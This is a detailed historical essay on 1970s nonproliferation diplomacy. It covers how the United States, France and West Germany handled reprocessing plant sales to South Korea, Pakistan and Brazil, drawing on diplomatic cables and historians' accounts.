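The United States also offered South Korea help if it cancelled the plant. This included help with making low-enriched reactor fuel, training for its scientists, enrichment and reprocessing services abroad, and American support for a share in a multinational reprocessing plant in East Asia. Washington insisted that South Korea cancel first. On 14 January, Deputy Prime Minister Nam told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its position, according to Sneider's telegram, which the State Department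 relayed to Ottawa (1976). Nam asked for more time and for assurances about American help. Sneider replied that officials arriving from Washington on 22 January would give South Korea enough basis to cancel immediately, and that no further talks would follow until it had done so.

Nam was more worried about Canada. He doubted that South Korea could cancel by the 26th, and warned that if Canada then refused to sign, Park's office would hold the United States responsible. Sneider denied that Canada was acting on American orders and pointed out that the two countries competed for reactor sales. South Korea cancelled in time, and Canada signed on the 26th.

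### The comparison with Japan

South Korean officials repeatedly complained that the United States had not tried to stop Japan from buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France, even though Japan had not yet ratified the NPT. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

The Americans gave several reasons for treating South Korea differently from Japan. They said Japan had made its plans years earlier, when studies of reprocessing were more optimistic, and had a far bigger nuclear power programme. South Korea would not need to reprocess fuel for several years, if ever. Sneider added that Japan did not face North Korea across a demilitarised zone, and that a plutonium plant in South Korea would alarm North Korea, China and the Soviet Union.

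South Korea had the better legal argument. It had accepted the treaty's inspections, and Article IV promised members civilian technology in return. The American points about cost and timing were reasonable, but they were reasons for South Korea to reconsider its investment and hardly justified a foreign veto. The strategic argument against the plant was stronger, particularly since Lodal and Elliott feared that a South Korean bomb might lead Japan to build one too.

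The most important difference was the evidence that Park had ordered a weapons programme, but American diplomats did not use it. Lord and Miller (1975), in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*, noted that the United States had made its August request without disclosing its concerns about South Korea's weapons intentions. The American case therefore looked discriminatory to South Korean officials who did not know about the programme. The proposed multinational plant was meant to reduce the difference in treatment, but Japan had become less interested in it, and Habib and Lord wanted any such plant outside the Korean peninsula.

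### France's price

France asked little in return for letting South Korea cancel the plant. During the London talks, Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the IAEA's board, told the Americans that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales. According to Burr, he added that France would not object to a cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its termination costs. Lodal and Elliott put the company's spending to date at $4 million, about a sixtieth of the credits for Kori-2. That figure excludes the profit the company expected from the finished plant.

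The sum was small, but Washington could not find an acceptable way to pay it. Lodal and Elliott thought Congress would see a direct payment as "buying them off", and they could not see how to compensate South Korea through aid, which Congress had already reduced. They concluded that the United States would have to either make South Korea bear the cost or ignore the French demand and risk losing France's cooperation in London.

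It is unclear whether Saint-Gobain recovered its money. Choi and Lee describe the contract up to its cancellation but don't mention a payment. In November 1975, Habib and Lord reported that France had again promised not to object, and they mentioned no condition about costs. If anyone paid, it was most likely South Korea, since it cancelled the contract, but this is an inference.

France's larger commercial interest was in reactors, which it later sold to South Korea. The State Department told its diplomats in December that the United States was not trying to shut France out of the Korean market for reactors and fuel, and did not want to appear to seek a commercial advantage while the French were cooperating. This reassurance probably mattered more than the $4 million, because it meant France could give up the reprocessing plant and still compete for the more valuable orders.

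### Did France really leave the decision to the buyer?

Formally, South Korea ended the deal. Kissinger's advisers had considered asking France to cancel too, but most of the bureaus opposed this because France had far less influence in Seoul than the United States and asking for its help would show American weakness. Lord and Miller instead prepared an answer in case the French ambassador raised the question: Washington would welcome it if France, "in its own interests", came to a similar judgement.

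By then France may already have done so. Choi and Lee cite a letter from the deputy head of the South Korean research institute, who met Saint-Gobain's representative in Japan between 10 and 12 December 1975. The representative told him that President Giscard d'Estaing was withholding approval of the project because he feared South Korea's purposes were not entirely peaceful. South Korea offered further assurances, but the approval still did not come. Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up the plant when it realised France would not deliver it.

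This account rests heavily on what one salesman told a frustrated customer, but it fits what France was telling Washington, that it would not speed up the project. France had also stopped a reprocessing sale to Taiwan without any American request. Giscard had a domestic reason to prefer that South Korea cancel. The CEA and Gaullist politicians favoured nuclear exports, and breaking a signed contract under American pressure would have angered them. Choi and Lee argue that he also wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's nuclear forces. France did ask for such help that autumn, but the evidence that this wish influenced his decision on South Korea is mostly timing.

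Historians also disagree about why Park gave up the plant. Some argue that he traded it for a firmer American commitment to defend South Korea. Han objects that they show only that the two events happened at about the same time, and argues that the offer of civilian nuclear cooperation persuaded him. The January telegram supports Han, since Nam spoke of reactors, costs and American assistance. So does the fact that Habib and Lord had explicitly ruled out threatening the alliance, although the message they drafted for Sneider still warned that the plant could "seriously affect our political and security relationships". According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the CIA concluded in 1978 that Park had ended the talks with France to avoid friction with the United States. He did not suspend the weapons programme itself until December 1976.

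These explanations are compatible. By January 1976, American and Canadian pressure had forced South Korea to choose between the French contract and the Canadian reactor, which came with a good chance of the American loan. France was in no hurry to carry out the contract, so it was doubtful that South Korea would ever receive the plant. If France had pressed ahead with the plant and offered its own reactors on easy credit, Park would have had a real alternative.

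## Why did France cancel the plant it had sold to Pakistan?

France cancelled the sale because Pakistan refused to. Washington had first pressed Pakistan to cancel, while France promised not to object, an approach that had just worked in South Korea. But neither Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, nor the general who overthrew him would give up the plant. Meanwhile, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing took control of nuclear exports from the politicians and officials who had arranged the sale. His government decided in late October 1977 to stop the sale, and the news came out from Pakistan in August 1978.

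### The sale and its French supporters

Pakistan's atomic energy commission signed the contract with Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN) in October 1974, five months after India's nuclear test. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) dates it to December. SGN, which also signed with South Korea in April 1975, was to build a reprocessing plant at Chashma. American officials suspected that Pakistan wanted to match the Indian explosion.

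The company's contract also needed the two governments' agreement and IAEA safeguards, which took until March 1976. According to *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire* (Soutou, 2011), Prime Minister Jacques Chirac, who led the Gaullist party, had negotiated for France. Soutou sees the sale and a reactor contract with Iraq partly as ways to earn back some of what France was spending on Middle Eastern oil.

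The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, also wanted the sale. Under its head, André Giraud, it was building up every stage of the fuel cycle, and French negotiators used that range to compete with West German companies. Many Gaullists saw a strategic benefit, because they thought more nuclear states would weaken the dominance of the two superpowers and leave more room for a middle-sized power like France. The foreign ministry was more cautious, but it had few experts of its own and relied on the CEA's. Sarkar cites a letter in which a CEA expert assured a ministry official that anyone could do reprocessing.

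Giscard thought that the spread of nuclear weapons was destabilising. He told his staff that he was "indignant" at Giraud's export policy, according to a January 1977 note by Jean-Marie Soutou, the foreign ministry's secretary general. But he had won the presidency narrowly in 1974 with Gaullist support and could not easily overrule Chirac.

In September 1975 the French government told the Americans that it would not cancel the contract but would not oppose their efforts to make Pakistan cancel it. As in the South Korean case, a cancellation by the buyer would spare Giscard from breaking a contract under American pressure. Sarkar adds a financial reason. If Pakistan withdrew, French companies could not demand compensation from their own government, as a Canadian company had done after losing a contract in India.

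### What Washington tried in 1976

The United States did not press Pakistan hard until the deal was almost complete. In early February 1976, Atherton (1976) urged quick action in *Demarche to Pakistan on Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* because the IAEA's board was due to consider the safeguards agreement on 25 February. On 19 February, Joseph Sisco, a senior American diplomat, called in Pakistan's ambassador, Yaqub Khan, and asked Pakistan to reconsider both the French plant and a heavy-water plant it hoped to buy from West Germany (State Department, *Telegram 40475 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan*, 1976). With both plants, Pakistan could have followed India's route to a bomb.

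Kissinger also wrote to Jean Sauvagnargues, the French foreign minister. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* summarises his answer of 16 March. Sauvagnargues said that France had kept Washington informed and that the Americans had had almost a year to raise the matter with Pakistan. He called their "campaign against our nuclear exports" tendentious and saw no reason not to sign that week. France, Pakistan and the IAEA signed the safeguards agreement two days later.

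The next day President Ford wrote to Bhutto (Ford 1976, *Letter from Ford to Bhutto, 19 March 1976*). He acknowledged Bhutto's assurances of peaceful purposes but argued that other countries would suspect that a sensitive plant under one country's control might later be put to a different use. Bhutto replied that Pakistan's programme was nearly two decades old, entirely peaceful and under strict safeguards (Bhutto 1976, *Letter from Bhutto to Ford, 30 March 1976*). This did not address Ford's worry about what a future government might do with Pakistan's plutonium, because safeguards could show only how it was being used at the time.

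The United States treated France more gently, and had favours to offer. The American company Control Data wanted to sell France an advanced computer for its nuclear weapons programme, but a policy dating from 1964 did not allow such sales. Shortly before Giscard's state visit in May 1976, Kissinger advised Ford to make an exception, writing that this could make France more cooperative about sensitive exports, "such as national reprocessing facilities". Ford was also deciding how much secret help to keep giving France with its missiles, warhead safety and underground testing. On 17 May he told his advisers that he would go ahead with what he had already approved, and that they could then consider future cooperation "in connection with leverage".

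Sarkar argues that such bargains made France more cooperative than West Germany, to which Washington had less to offer. They may have helped bring France into the London talks, but they did not stop the sale to Pakistan. At the end of his visit, Giscard defended the sale in an American television interview broadcast on 23 May. According to a 1976 news report reprinted in Dawn (2026), he said it had "all possible guarantees" against military use and that such plants normally produced fuel for electricity. He also said he and Ford had not reached agreement.

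The United States had more to offer Pakistan, which wanted American combat aircraft. By July Bhutto had rejected Ford's request. According to *Kissinger's Interim Decisions Regarding Pakistan's Nuclear Acquisition* (Elliott and Oakley, 1976), State Department officials then recommended that Kissinger tell Bhutto that Washington would consider no military aid, and above all no A-7 attack aircraft, until Pakistan cancelled the plant. Most of the officials also wanted to ask the Shah of Iran to offer Pakistan a share in a multinational reprocessing plant he planned to build.

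In August Kissinger went to Pakistan and offered to sell it 110 A-7s if it cancelled the plant, saying that Congress would probably approve the sale. He could also threaten a cutoff of aid. The Symington amendment, which Congress had passed on 30 June, barred economic and military aid to countries that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing plants without full-scope safeguards. Pakistan did not accept safeguards on everything it might build, so it would lose its aid if it took delivery.

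Bhutto turned the aircraft down. The A-7s were a new offer, so Pakistan could refuse them without losing anything it already had, whereas South Korea had risked losing reactors it was about to buy. The publicity also made it harder for Bhutto to accept. Indian diplomats in Washington, who had good reason to want the plant stopped, reported that Kissinger's tactics had probably made a settlement more difficult. Bhutto had insisted so often on going ahead that giving up the plant would now look like "abject surrender". Late in the year, Yaqub Khan asked Kissinger to postpone the search for a solution until after Pakistan's elections, because the plant was close to becoming a major political problem for Bhutto.

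When Kissinger stopped in France on his way home, the French press attacked him for interfering in the country's exports. Chirac publicly rejected a proposal for three-way talks with the United States and Pakistan, saying the sale was a matter of French sovereignty.

### Giscard takes over nuclear exports

Chirac resigned later that month, after a wider conflict with President Giscard. Giscard replaced him with the loyal Raymond Barre and appointed a new foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, who was more committed to nonproliferation than Sauvagnargues had been.

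In September 1976 Giscard created a nuclear export council, the Conseil de politique nucléaire extérieure, which reported to him. Its members were the prime minister, five other ministers, the head of the CEA and the president's chief of staff. The CEA now needed the council's approval for its foreign dealings, including promises of technology and the accompanying loans. Soutou thinks this was when the foreign ministry's more cautious views could first reliably reach the president.

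The council soon concluded that existing international safeguards were not enough. In October it turned down Iran's request for a reprocessing plant like the Pakistani one. The Iranians were understandably furious, since they belonged to the NPT and Pakistan did not. Soutou suggests Paris may have thought an Iranian bomb would be more dangerous than a Pakistani one. Also, unlike canceling Pakistan's plant, refusing Iran broke no contract, because France had agreed to sell Iran power reactors but not a reprocessing plant.

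Opinion among French officials was changing for other reasons. In September a foreign ministry planning paper reversed the old Gaullist argument. It said that more nuclear states would hardly affect the superpowers but would reduce the standing of a medium-sized nuclear power such as France. On this view France had its own interest in limiting their number.

Giscard still did not want voters to think he was following American orders. On 1 October, de Guiringaud told Ford and Kissinger that France wanted its policy "to appear" independent, although it was coordinating with Washington. He asked them for advance notice of any American statement so France could issue its own first.

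In mid-December 1976, a month before Jimmy Carter became president, France announced that it would no longer sell reprocessing plants abroad. The decision apparently did not affect the contract with Pakistan, according to The Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976). France also promised to guarantee fuel for any country that bought a French reactor, so that customers would not need their own enrichment or reprocessing plants.

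The exemption covered the plant Washington most wanted to stop, but the two governments were already working together on it in private. In January 1977 Kissinger wrote to de Guiringaud to welcome the moratorium and added that the Americans had contacted Bhutto "as was agreed in Brussels", according to the State Department's *Telegram 10323 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*. The moratorium let Giscard change France's policy without breaking a contract, and left Washington to keep trying to stop the plant from the Pakistani side.

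### From exemption to cancellation

Hilfrich found in the German records that, less than two months after the moratorium, French officials told the West Germans they would also give up the Pakistani contract if Carter could persuade Pakistan to agree. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCO (1977), heard much the same. The FCO expected no agreement before Pakistan's election on 7 March and noted that work at Chashma was continuing. Canada had already cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan.

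The day after that election, Jean-Marie Soutou met West German officials, who were defending their own sale to Brazil. They argued that refusing to export technology discriminated against developing countries. Soutou disagreed and said this was a military question in which commercial considerations "always have to take a backseat". His government had not yet given up its sale to Pakistan, but its position was clearly changing.

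In July 1977 General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto and kept the project going. In August Congress passed the Glenn amendment, which separately covered transfers of reprocessing technology, and by the following year the United States had suspended aid and military sales to Pakistan. Pakistan still did not cancel. By late October the French foreign ministry had decided to stop the deal. Jean-Marie Soutou acknowledged to the West Germans that France and West Germany were no longer in the same position, and that this would make West Germany's contract with Brazil harder to defend.

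France looked for a way out of the deal without simply breaking its word. It proposed redesigning the plant so that it could not produce plutonium suitable for weapons, but Pakistan refused. Soutou does not name the process, but it was almost certainly coprocessing, an alternative that American diplomats discussed in cables from 1978. In coprocessing, the operator leaves some of the uranium mixed with the plutonium. The mixture can still go into reactor fuel, but a bomb-maker would first have to separate out the plutonium.

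The change would have given limited protection, because a country that could run the plant could probably also learn to do the extra separation. It was more useful as a test of Pakistan's intentions. If Pakistan wanted the plutonium for fuel, as it said, it would have lost little by accepting the change. Pakistan could fairly reply that it had signed a contract for a different plant, with safeguards that the IAEA had approved. But its refusal gave Giscard a reason to stop the sale, which he could defend as his own nonproliferation policy.

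At a meeting on 6 January 1978, Giscard told Carter that France would not deliver the plant's equipment. He also promised that France would supply its customers only with technology that did not let them produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium. On 9 August he wrote to Zia proposing that the two countries study how to "harmonize" the contract with the requirements of nonproliferation, as France defined them, but he did not offer coprocessing or any other version of the plant in the letter. Zia then said publicly that France had cancelled.

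### Why France would not announce it

The Carter administration was pleased by the news. It was considering whether to resume aid and military sales to Pakistan and would have to consult Congress first. The State Department's *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978) explained to the embassy in Paris that it would help to have France's assurance that the deal was definitely off. Washington also wanted France to confirm that it had transferred no equipment, material or technology since 4 August 1977, when the Glenn amendment became law.

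André Jacomet, the French foreign ministry's adviser on nonproliferation, at first saw no obstacle to giving this assurance, but he refused when the American negotiator Gerard Smith asked him for it on 11 September. Jacomet had spoken to Jean-Marie Soutou that day, and the government had decided not to say publicly that the contract was over. According to US Embassy Vienna's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978), Jacomet insisted that France was not going back on its decision. He said that French public opinion was still a problem, and that Chirac and the Gaullists would probably make an issue of the cancellation if the government publicised it. He thought the situation was now "rather good" and wanted to keep it as quiet as possible.

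Smith offered to keep the assurance confidential. Jacomet answered that anything France told Congress would eventually appear in the American press, and suggested that the Americans quote Zia instead. Smith warned him that without the assurance it would be harder to restart aid to Pakistan. The secrecy that protected Giscard at home therefore made it harder to reward Pakistan for losing the plant.

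France was equally cautious about the two French technicians still working at Chashma. They were helping with the shell of the building, and Jacomet said they had no part in its sensitive sections. France meant to bring them home eventually, but doing so at once would have attracted attention. Ten days later, Jacomet denied a report in the magazine *Le Point* that a French company had a licence to export centrifuges for the reprocessing plant. US Embassy Paris' *Update on French Pakistani Reprocessing Situation* (1978) reports that he blamed careless journalism and people who wanted to undermine Giscard's decision. He also hinted that France might give a formal assurance after all if Washington asked at a higher level.

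France was also trying to avoid a quarrel with Pakistan. In November, Zia's adviser, Agha Shahi, brought Giscard a letter expressing the "firm hope" that the decision would not damage cooperation in other fields. Pakistan was interested in buying French missiles and Mirage aircraft. Shahi also asked for talks on storing plutonium, and Jacomet agreed to let experts discuss it. Smith asked why Pakistan needed such talks if it was not going to produce any plutonium. Jacomet saw the contradiction and said he had agreed only to keep the conversation going. According to the State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978), France wanted to avoid a confrontation at least until Zia's government had decided whether to execute Bhutto, whom it had put on trial.

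### What Pakistan kept, and what France paid

France withheld the plant's equipment, but Pakistan had a partly finished building and, according to Soutou, apparently already had the plans. In September 1978 a member of Giscard's staff told the American embassy that Pakistan was determined to complete the plant and was looking for another supplier (US Embassy Paris' *Elysée Views on Reprocessing Issues* (1978)). By November France had evidence that Pakistan would try to finish the work alone. Jacomet expected this to take much longer, and thought Pakistan might never master the sensitive technology. The cancellation ended French help but could not take back the knowledge SGN had handed over. It also did not affect Pakistan's secret work on centrifuges to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb.

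The two governments argued over money until the early 1990s, when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif visited Paris and France agreed to compensate Pakistan for its investment in infrastructure for the plant. According to a summary of an FCO file, the sum was 650 million francs, or roughly $120 million at the exchange rates of the time. Pakistan received it as credit towards buying French goods. During the same visit, France agreed to sell Pakistan three minesweepers for 1,300 million francs.

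Pakistan had to spend the credit in France, so the money went back to French companies as orders, and the settlement cost the French economy less than 650 million francs. It also came well over a decade late, after Giscard had left office. The sum covered Pakistan's own spending, not the price of the plant or SGN's loss, and Soutou gives no figure for either.

### What the closed archives leave open

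Almost everything known about the decision comes from what French officials told foreigners. American cables and West German records show when France changed its position, and Soutou adds some private papers from the foreign ministry. But he did not get permission to consult the nuclear policy files from Giscard's presidency. No public record shows what the export council said about Pakistan, or whether the October 1977 decision began there or in the foreign ministry.

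Giscard's motives are hard to judge because French officials had good reason to tell Washington that he was acting on principle, and to tell the West Germans that commerce came second. In February 1977, France was prepared to cancel only if Pakistan agreed. By October it was ready to cancel without Pakistan's agreement, and the documents do not explain why. The reason may have been Carter's pressure, the coup, or the lack of any sign that Pakistan would give way. The documents also do not show whether Washington promised anything in return that year. The bargains that Sarkar has documented all date from Ford's presidency.

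The delay until August 1978 is easier to explain. France held parliamentary elections that March, and Giscard needed the Gaullists to keep the left out of power, so he would have had little reason to start a fight with Chirac over Pakistan beforehand. This is an inference from the timing, but it fits the fear of Chirac that Jacomet admitted to in September.

### Selling the service instead of the plant

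France could accept the moratorium partly because it could charge other countries to reprocess their used fuel at its own large plant at La Hague, in Normandy. Hilfrich finds that French officials realised this service was more profitable than helping customers to build their own plants. A customer with its own plant would no longer need La Hague and might begin to compete with it. Jean-Marie Soutou described the new policy as replacing exports of reprocessing technology with the "credible guarantee of a full fuel cycle service".

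The service also suited the reactor business. By the late 1970s, Soutou writes, France was the only country apart from the United States and the Soviet Union that could promise its reactor customers every kind of fuel they might need. In early 1978 French officials considered going further by taking back used fuel from French-built reactors for reprocessing and returning the plutonium only as the customer needed it for civilian purposes. This would have kept dangerous material out of the customer's hands and kept the reprocessing work in France. Because of the closed archives, Soutou could not establish what became of the idea.

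French and American interests only partly overlapped. Carter wanted to discourage reprocessing in general, and French officials suspected he was trying to deprive their industry of its lead. They could not see why the Americans worried so much about plutonium, since they thought enriching uranium, especially with centrifuges, was a faster way to a bomb. France therefore gave up selling reprocessing plants but continued to defend reprocessing itself. French officials grew more comfortable with American policy once it was clear that Carter's and Congress's plans would restrict new plants but not existing ones like La Hague.

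The commercial argument explains the moratorium better than the cancellation. Pakistan had very little used fuel to send to La Hague, so France could not expect to make up for the lost sale with a reprocessing contract. Cancelling also put other business at risk, because France hoped to sell nuclear equipment to Muslim countries and did not want a reputation for abandoning them. If France had cared only about profit, it would have made sense to stop new sales and complete the old one, which was its policy in December 1976. Giscard went further because he had come to see this particular plant as dangerous, because he wanted good relations with Washington, or probably both.

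West Germany had no comparable business to fall back on. When Giscard met Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in February 1977, they agreed that France was in the stronger position. France had nuclear weapons and a complete fuel cycle, and its nuclear industry made money at home, while West Germany's depended on exports.

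## Why did West Germany keep its Brazil contract but renounce later ones?

Brazil had offered West Germany an order for up to eight power reactors, but only as part of a package that included enrichment and reprocessing plants. Withholding those plants would have put the reactor orders at risk, and West Germany's reactor builder badly needed those orders. Later sales were much easier to give up, because the other likely customer, Iran, did not expect a reprocessing plant for about ten years. Despite President Carter's objections, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt approved sending Brazil the blueprints in the spring of 1977. In June his government renounced further exports of reprocessing plants.

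### The deal of June 1975

West Germany and Brazil signed their agreement on 27 June 1975. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020) calls it the largest technology sale an industrial country had ever made to a developing one. Brazil would buy up to eight reactors by 1990. West Germany would also provide an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, train hundreds of Brazilian specialists, and help Brazil find and mine uranium. In return, West Germany would receive some of the uranium. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) puts the agreement's value at about 12 billion marks in the long run.

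Gall (1976) reported that the Kreditanstalt für Wiederaufbau, a West German state development bank, would finance half the debt at 7.25 per cent. Nuclebras, Brazil's new state nuclear company, would in turn pay to develop the jet nozzle enrichment method, which had only reached the pilot stage.

In the jet-nozzle process, a plant mixes uranium hexafluoride gas with a much lighter gas and forces the mixture at high speed around a tight curve. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier, so they swing further towards the outside. A sharp edge can then separate the inner part of the stream, which contains slightly more uranium-235. Each pass enriches the uranium only slightly, so a full plant needs many passes and an enormous amount of electricity.

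E. W. Becker had developed the process at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, and it needed a large plant to become commercial. Bandarra writes that West Germany could not build one at home because the Paris agreements of 1954, which restored its sovereignty, barred it from enriching uranium there. The ban cannot have been absolute, since Schmidt concluded a few years later that the country needed an enrichment plant of its own. Even so, a plant in Brazil would prove the technology largely at Brazil's expense.

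West German officials presented the jet nozzle's inefficiency as a safety feature. They claimed that its product would contain less than 40 per cent uranium-235, too little for a bomb. Peter Hermes, who led the negotiations for the Foreign Office, argued that Brazil would find the process difficult to misuse. But South Africa had obtained a licence for the process in 1974, and Patti and Spektor report that its scientists later adapted it to make weapons-grade uranium.

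### Why Brazil left Westinghouse

Westinghouse, an American company, won the contract for Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1, in 1971 with the cheapest bid and a loan from the US Export-Import Bank. But the US government would not let it sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, and Brazil's military government wanted both. Brazil imported nearly all of its oil, and the government saw control of the full fuel cycle as a step towards becoming a major power.

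Brazilian officials began looking for new partners in February 1974, three months before India's nuclear test and half a year before the United States made some of its fuel contracts conditional. The fuel decision did give Brazil a grievance, although the Bundestag's research service puts the cancelled American deliveries at only about $4 million, and Washington refunded what Brazil had already paid. Brazilian officials also resented that Egypt and Israel had kept their supplies.

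France refused to sell its enrichment technology and instead offered reactors with fuel from the Eurodif consortium. In early 1975 the American company Bechtel offered Brazil power plants and an enrichment plant, but the State Department said it would not permit the transfer. That left West Germany as the only supplier willing to sell the whole package.

Even West Germany would not sell the enrichment technology that Brazil wanted most, the gas centrifuge, which separates uranium isotopes in fast-spinning rotors. Centrifuges use far less electricity than jet nozzles and are easier to use for making weapons-grade uranium. West Germany shared the technology with Britain and the Netherlands through their joint enrichment company, Urenco, and could not export it without their consent, which both refused. In April 1975 Britain made what its diplomats called a "fairly strong" protest, and one of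 them accused West Germany of acting in a "fairly irresponsible way".

The veto may only have confirmed a decision Bonn had already made. Patti and Spektor find that West German officials ruled out selling centrifuges as early as May 1974 but did not tell the Brazilians for months, probably in part because they feared losing the deal. Hermes thought centrifuges too dangerous to sell. The Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s* gives more weight to American pressure. It also cites interviews in which Brazilian officials disagree about why their side accepted the jet nozzle. Some suggest the negotiators did not understand the technology. Rex Nazareth, a former head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, said they had no alternative once centrifuges were unavailable.

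### What Bonn stood to lose

Schmidt became chancellor in 1974, during an economic crisis. The trade unions, his party's traditional base, were growing discontented, and he looked to exports for jobs. According to Bandarra, Schmidt's government expected the Brazilian programme to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years. Bandarra takes the figure from a letter by the nuclear industry's technical society.

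The CIA's *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale* (1977) gave a lower estimate, that losing the whole contract could eliminate 20,000 jobs in the nuclear industry and perhaps many more in related ones. Kraftwerk Union, the reactor builder set up by Siemens and AEG, needed to sell six or seven reactors a year to make a profit. The eight for Brazil were half of all the foreign orders the West German industry had received since 1968.

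The reactors accounted for nearly all of this value. The CIA thought that if Brazil gave up the enrichment and reprocessing plants and still bought the reactors, West Germany's commercial loss would be "marginal". But it expected strong pressure in Brazil to cancel the rest of the deal if Bonn withheld the plants, partly because Brazilian leaders probably believed that other suppliers would gladly take West Germany's place. The sensitive plants mattered to Bonn mainly because offering them had won it the reactor orders.

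### Ford's quiet requests

In early March 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, asked West Germany to delay its agreement with Brazil until the suppliers could settle common rules in London. The West German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, delivered the reply on 21 March, and Iklé's agency reported it in the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The West German government saw little chance of a wider agreement among suppliers and would not wait any longer, in view of "the legitimate interests of our nuclear industry".

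Iklé replied that the IAEA had too few inspectors and that reprocessing plants would be especially hard to inspect. He also questioned why Brazil wanted a reprocessing plant when the United States, with more than fifty reactors, had none working. He was worried about Iran as well. Washington had refused to let Iran, an NPT member, store plutonium from American fuel, and West Germany was about to give Brazil more freedom than that.

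In *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the State Department acknowledged that the sale met many of the conditions the United States had proposed, and that Bonn had tried to get IAEA safeguards on all of Brazil's nuclear activities. It objected mainly to the precedent, because other suppliers could treat the German terms as the standard before the London talks had produced one.

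Pressure from the top of the Ford administration soon faded. Ford did not raise the subject when West Germany's president visited in mid-June 1975. Henry Kissinger was angry that American officials had leaked their objections to the press before speaking to Brazil. "We are not a nonproliferation agency," he told his staff. He valued Brazil as an anti-communist ally and feared that France would step in if the German deal collapsed. That October, Schmidt said publicly in the United States that Washington had never protested. Von Staden told him afterwards that this was wrong, but Kissinger's behaviour had made the mistake easy to make.

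By May 1976, Kissinger was more worried. He told Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, that the more he thought about regional reprocessing the less he liked it: "Maybe we shouldn't sell any." Hilfrich finds that the Americans then asked for a moratorium on further sensitive exports but conceded that they would not move against the Brazilian agreement. A year later, West Germany adopted much the same policy for reprocessing.

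### Dissent in the Foreign Office

Some West German diplomats shared the American objections. The Foreign Office's political section distrusted nuclear exports, while the trade section, through which Hermes had risen, strongly supported the agreement. In February 1975 Hellmuth Roth, the ministry's disarmament specialist, warned in a memorandum that the safeguards were too weak, but the draft that went to the cabinet followed Hermes's recommendation.

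Roth tried again before the signing and asked that Genscher see his memorandum. He called it a "self-delusion" to think that the sale was compatible with nonproliferation. He wrote that the government had to decide whether it was content with a merely verbal policy based on a legalistic reading of the treaty. Genscher wrote on the memorandum that he wanted consultations, but they never took place. In mid-November officials shelved it as "no longer urgent".

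Günter van Well, who headed the political section, accepted the Brazilian agreement once it had been made but tried to prevent others like it. In early July 1975 he recommended a moratorium on further deals until the suppliers had agreed on their guidelines, and advised against a treaty with Iran. Schmidt ignored this advice too. When he visited Iran that November, he told the Shah that West Germany would be guided only by its own interests and not by the suppliers' conference. This went well beyond the position the Foreign Office had prepared for him.

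### A secret approach to Brazil

After losing the November 1976 election, the Ford administration tried to persuade Brazil to withdraw from the contract, as South Korea had from its own. It offered economic help and guaranteed reactor fuel if Brazil gave up the sensitive plants. Brazilian officials answered that outright cancellation would be too difficult politically, but that "some arrangement for a moratorium" might be acceptable.

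On 28 December Seymour Rubin, an American lawyer close to Carter, flew to Brasília as a secret envoy of both the outgoing and incoming presidents. He met General Golbery do Couto e Silva, chief of staff to President Ernesto Geisel, who reacted favourably. Patti and Spektor write that Charles Robinson, the deputy secretary of state, met Geisel in early January. Geisel agreed to further talks as long as they stayed secret, because he was trying to loosen military rule and could not risk a quarrel with hardliners in the army.

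The secrecy did not last. Joseph Nye, the new administration's nonproliferation official, told American journalists off the record about negotiations to stop the transfers. Carter's vice-president, Walter Mondale, then went to Bonn to press the West Germans without involving Brazil. Finally, the State Department circulated a press release in which it claimed that Brazil had agreed to renegotiate. In mid-February the Brazilians said they were no longer interested.

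Geisel may never have intended to sign. Patti and Spektor found no document confirming Robinson's visit and rely on a 2010 telephone interview with him. In April 1977 the CIA judged that Brazil would almost certainly not yield to incentives or diplomatic pressure, but by then the dispute was public and retreat would have looked like surrender. According to the CIA, the West Germans would have preferred a Brazilian withdrawal if Washington would not relent, because they could have kept the reactor orders without breaking their word.

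### The quarrel over the blueprints

During his campaign, Carter had called for a moratorium on sensitive exports and had said it should apply to contracts already signed. Schmidt's first response was fairly mild. When Mondale asked him in November 1976 not to carry out the agreement before the inauguration, he agreed to wait and admitted in private that "political considerations" might force his government to relent. The next step under the contract was to send Brazil the blueprints for the plants.

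Hermes prepared for the talks in Washington by ruling out the alternatives. When a disarmament specialist suggested delaying the blueprints, Hermes objected. He also rejected an American idea that interested Genscher, which was to guarantee Brazil enriched uranium so that it would need neither plant. After Mondale's visit to Bonn in late January, American newspapers reported that Schmidt had agreed to look for ways to change the contract. Schmidt, who had asked for confidentiality, was furious.

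At the February talks, Hermes was willing to discuss nonproliferation in general but not the contract. He said that recent delays made the American fuel offer unreliable, and that it would compete with uranium Urenco was due to sell Brazil. When Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, warned that Brazil could use civilian technology to build a bomb, Hermes answered, "India was supplied by others." This was a fair criticism of the Americans, but it also conceded that a civilian programme could lead to a bomb. Christopher threatened "highly unwelcome consequences" if Bonn sent the blueprints without further consultation. Von Staden, who had attended the talks, wrote privately to Genscher to recommend more flexibility, including three-way talks with Brazil.

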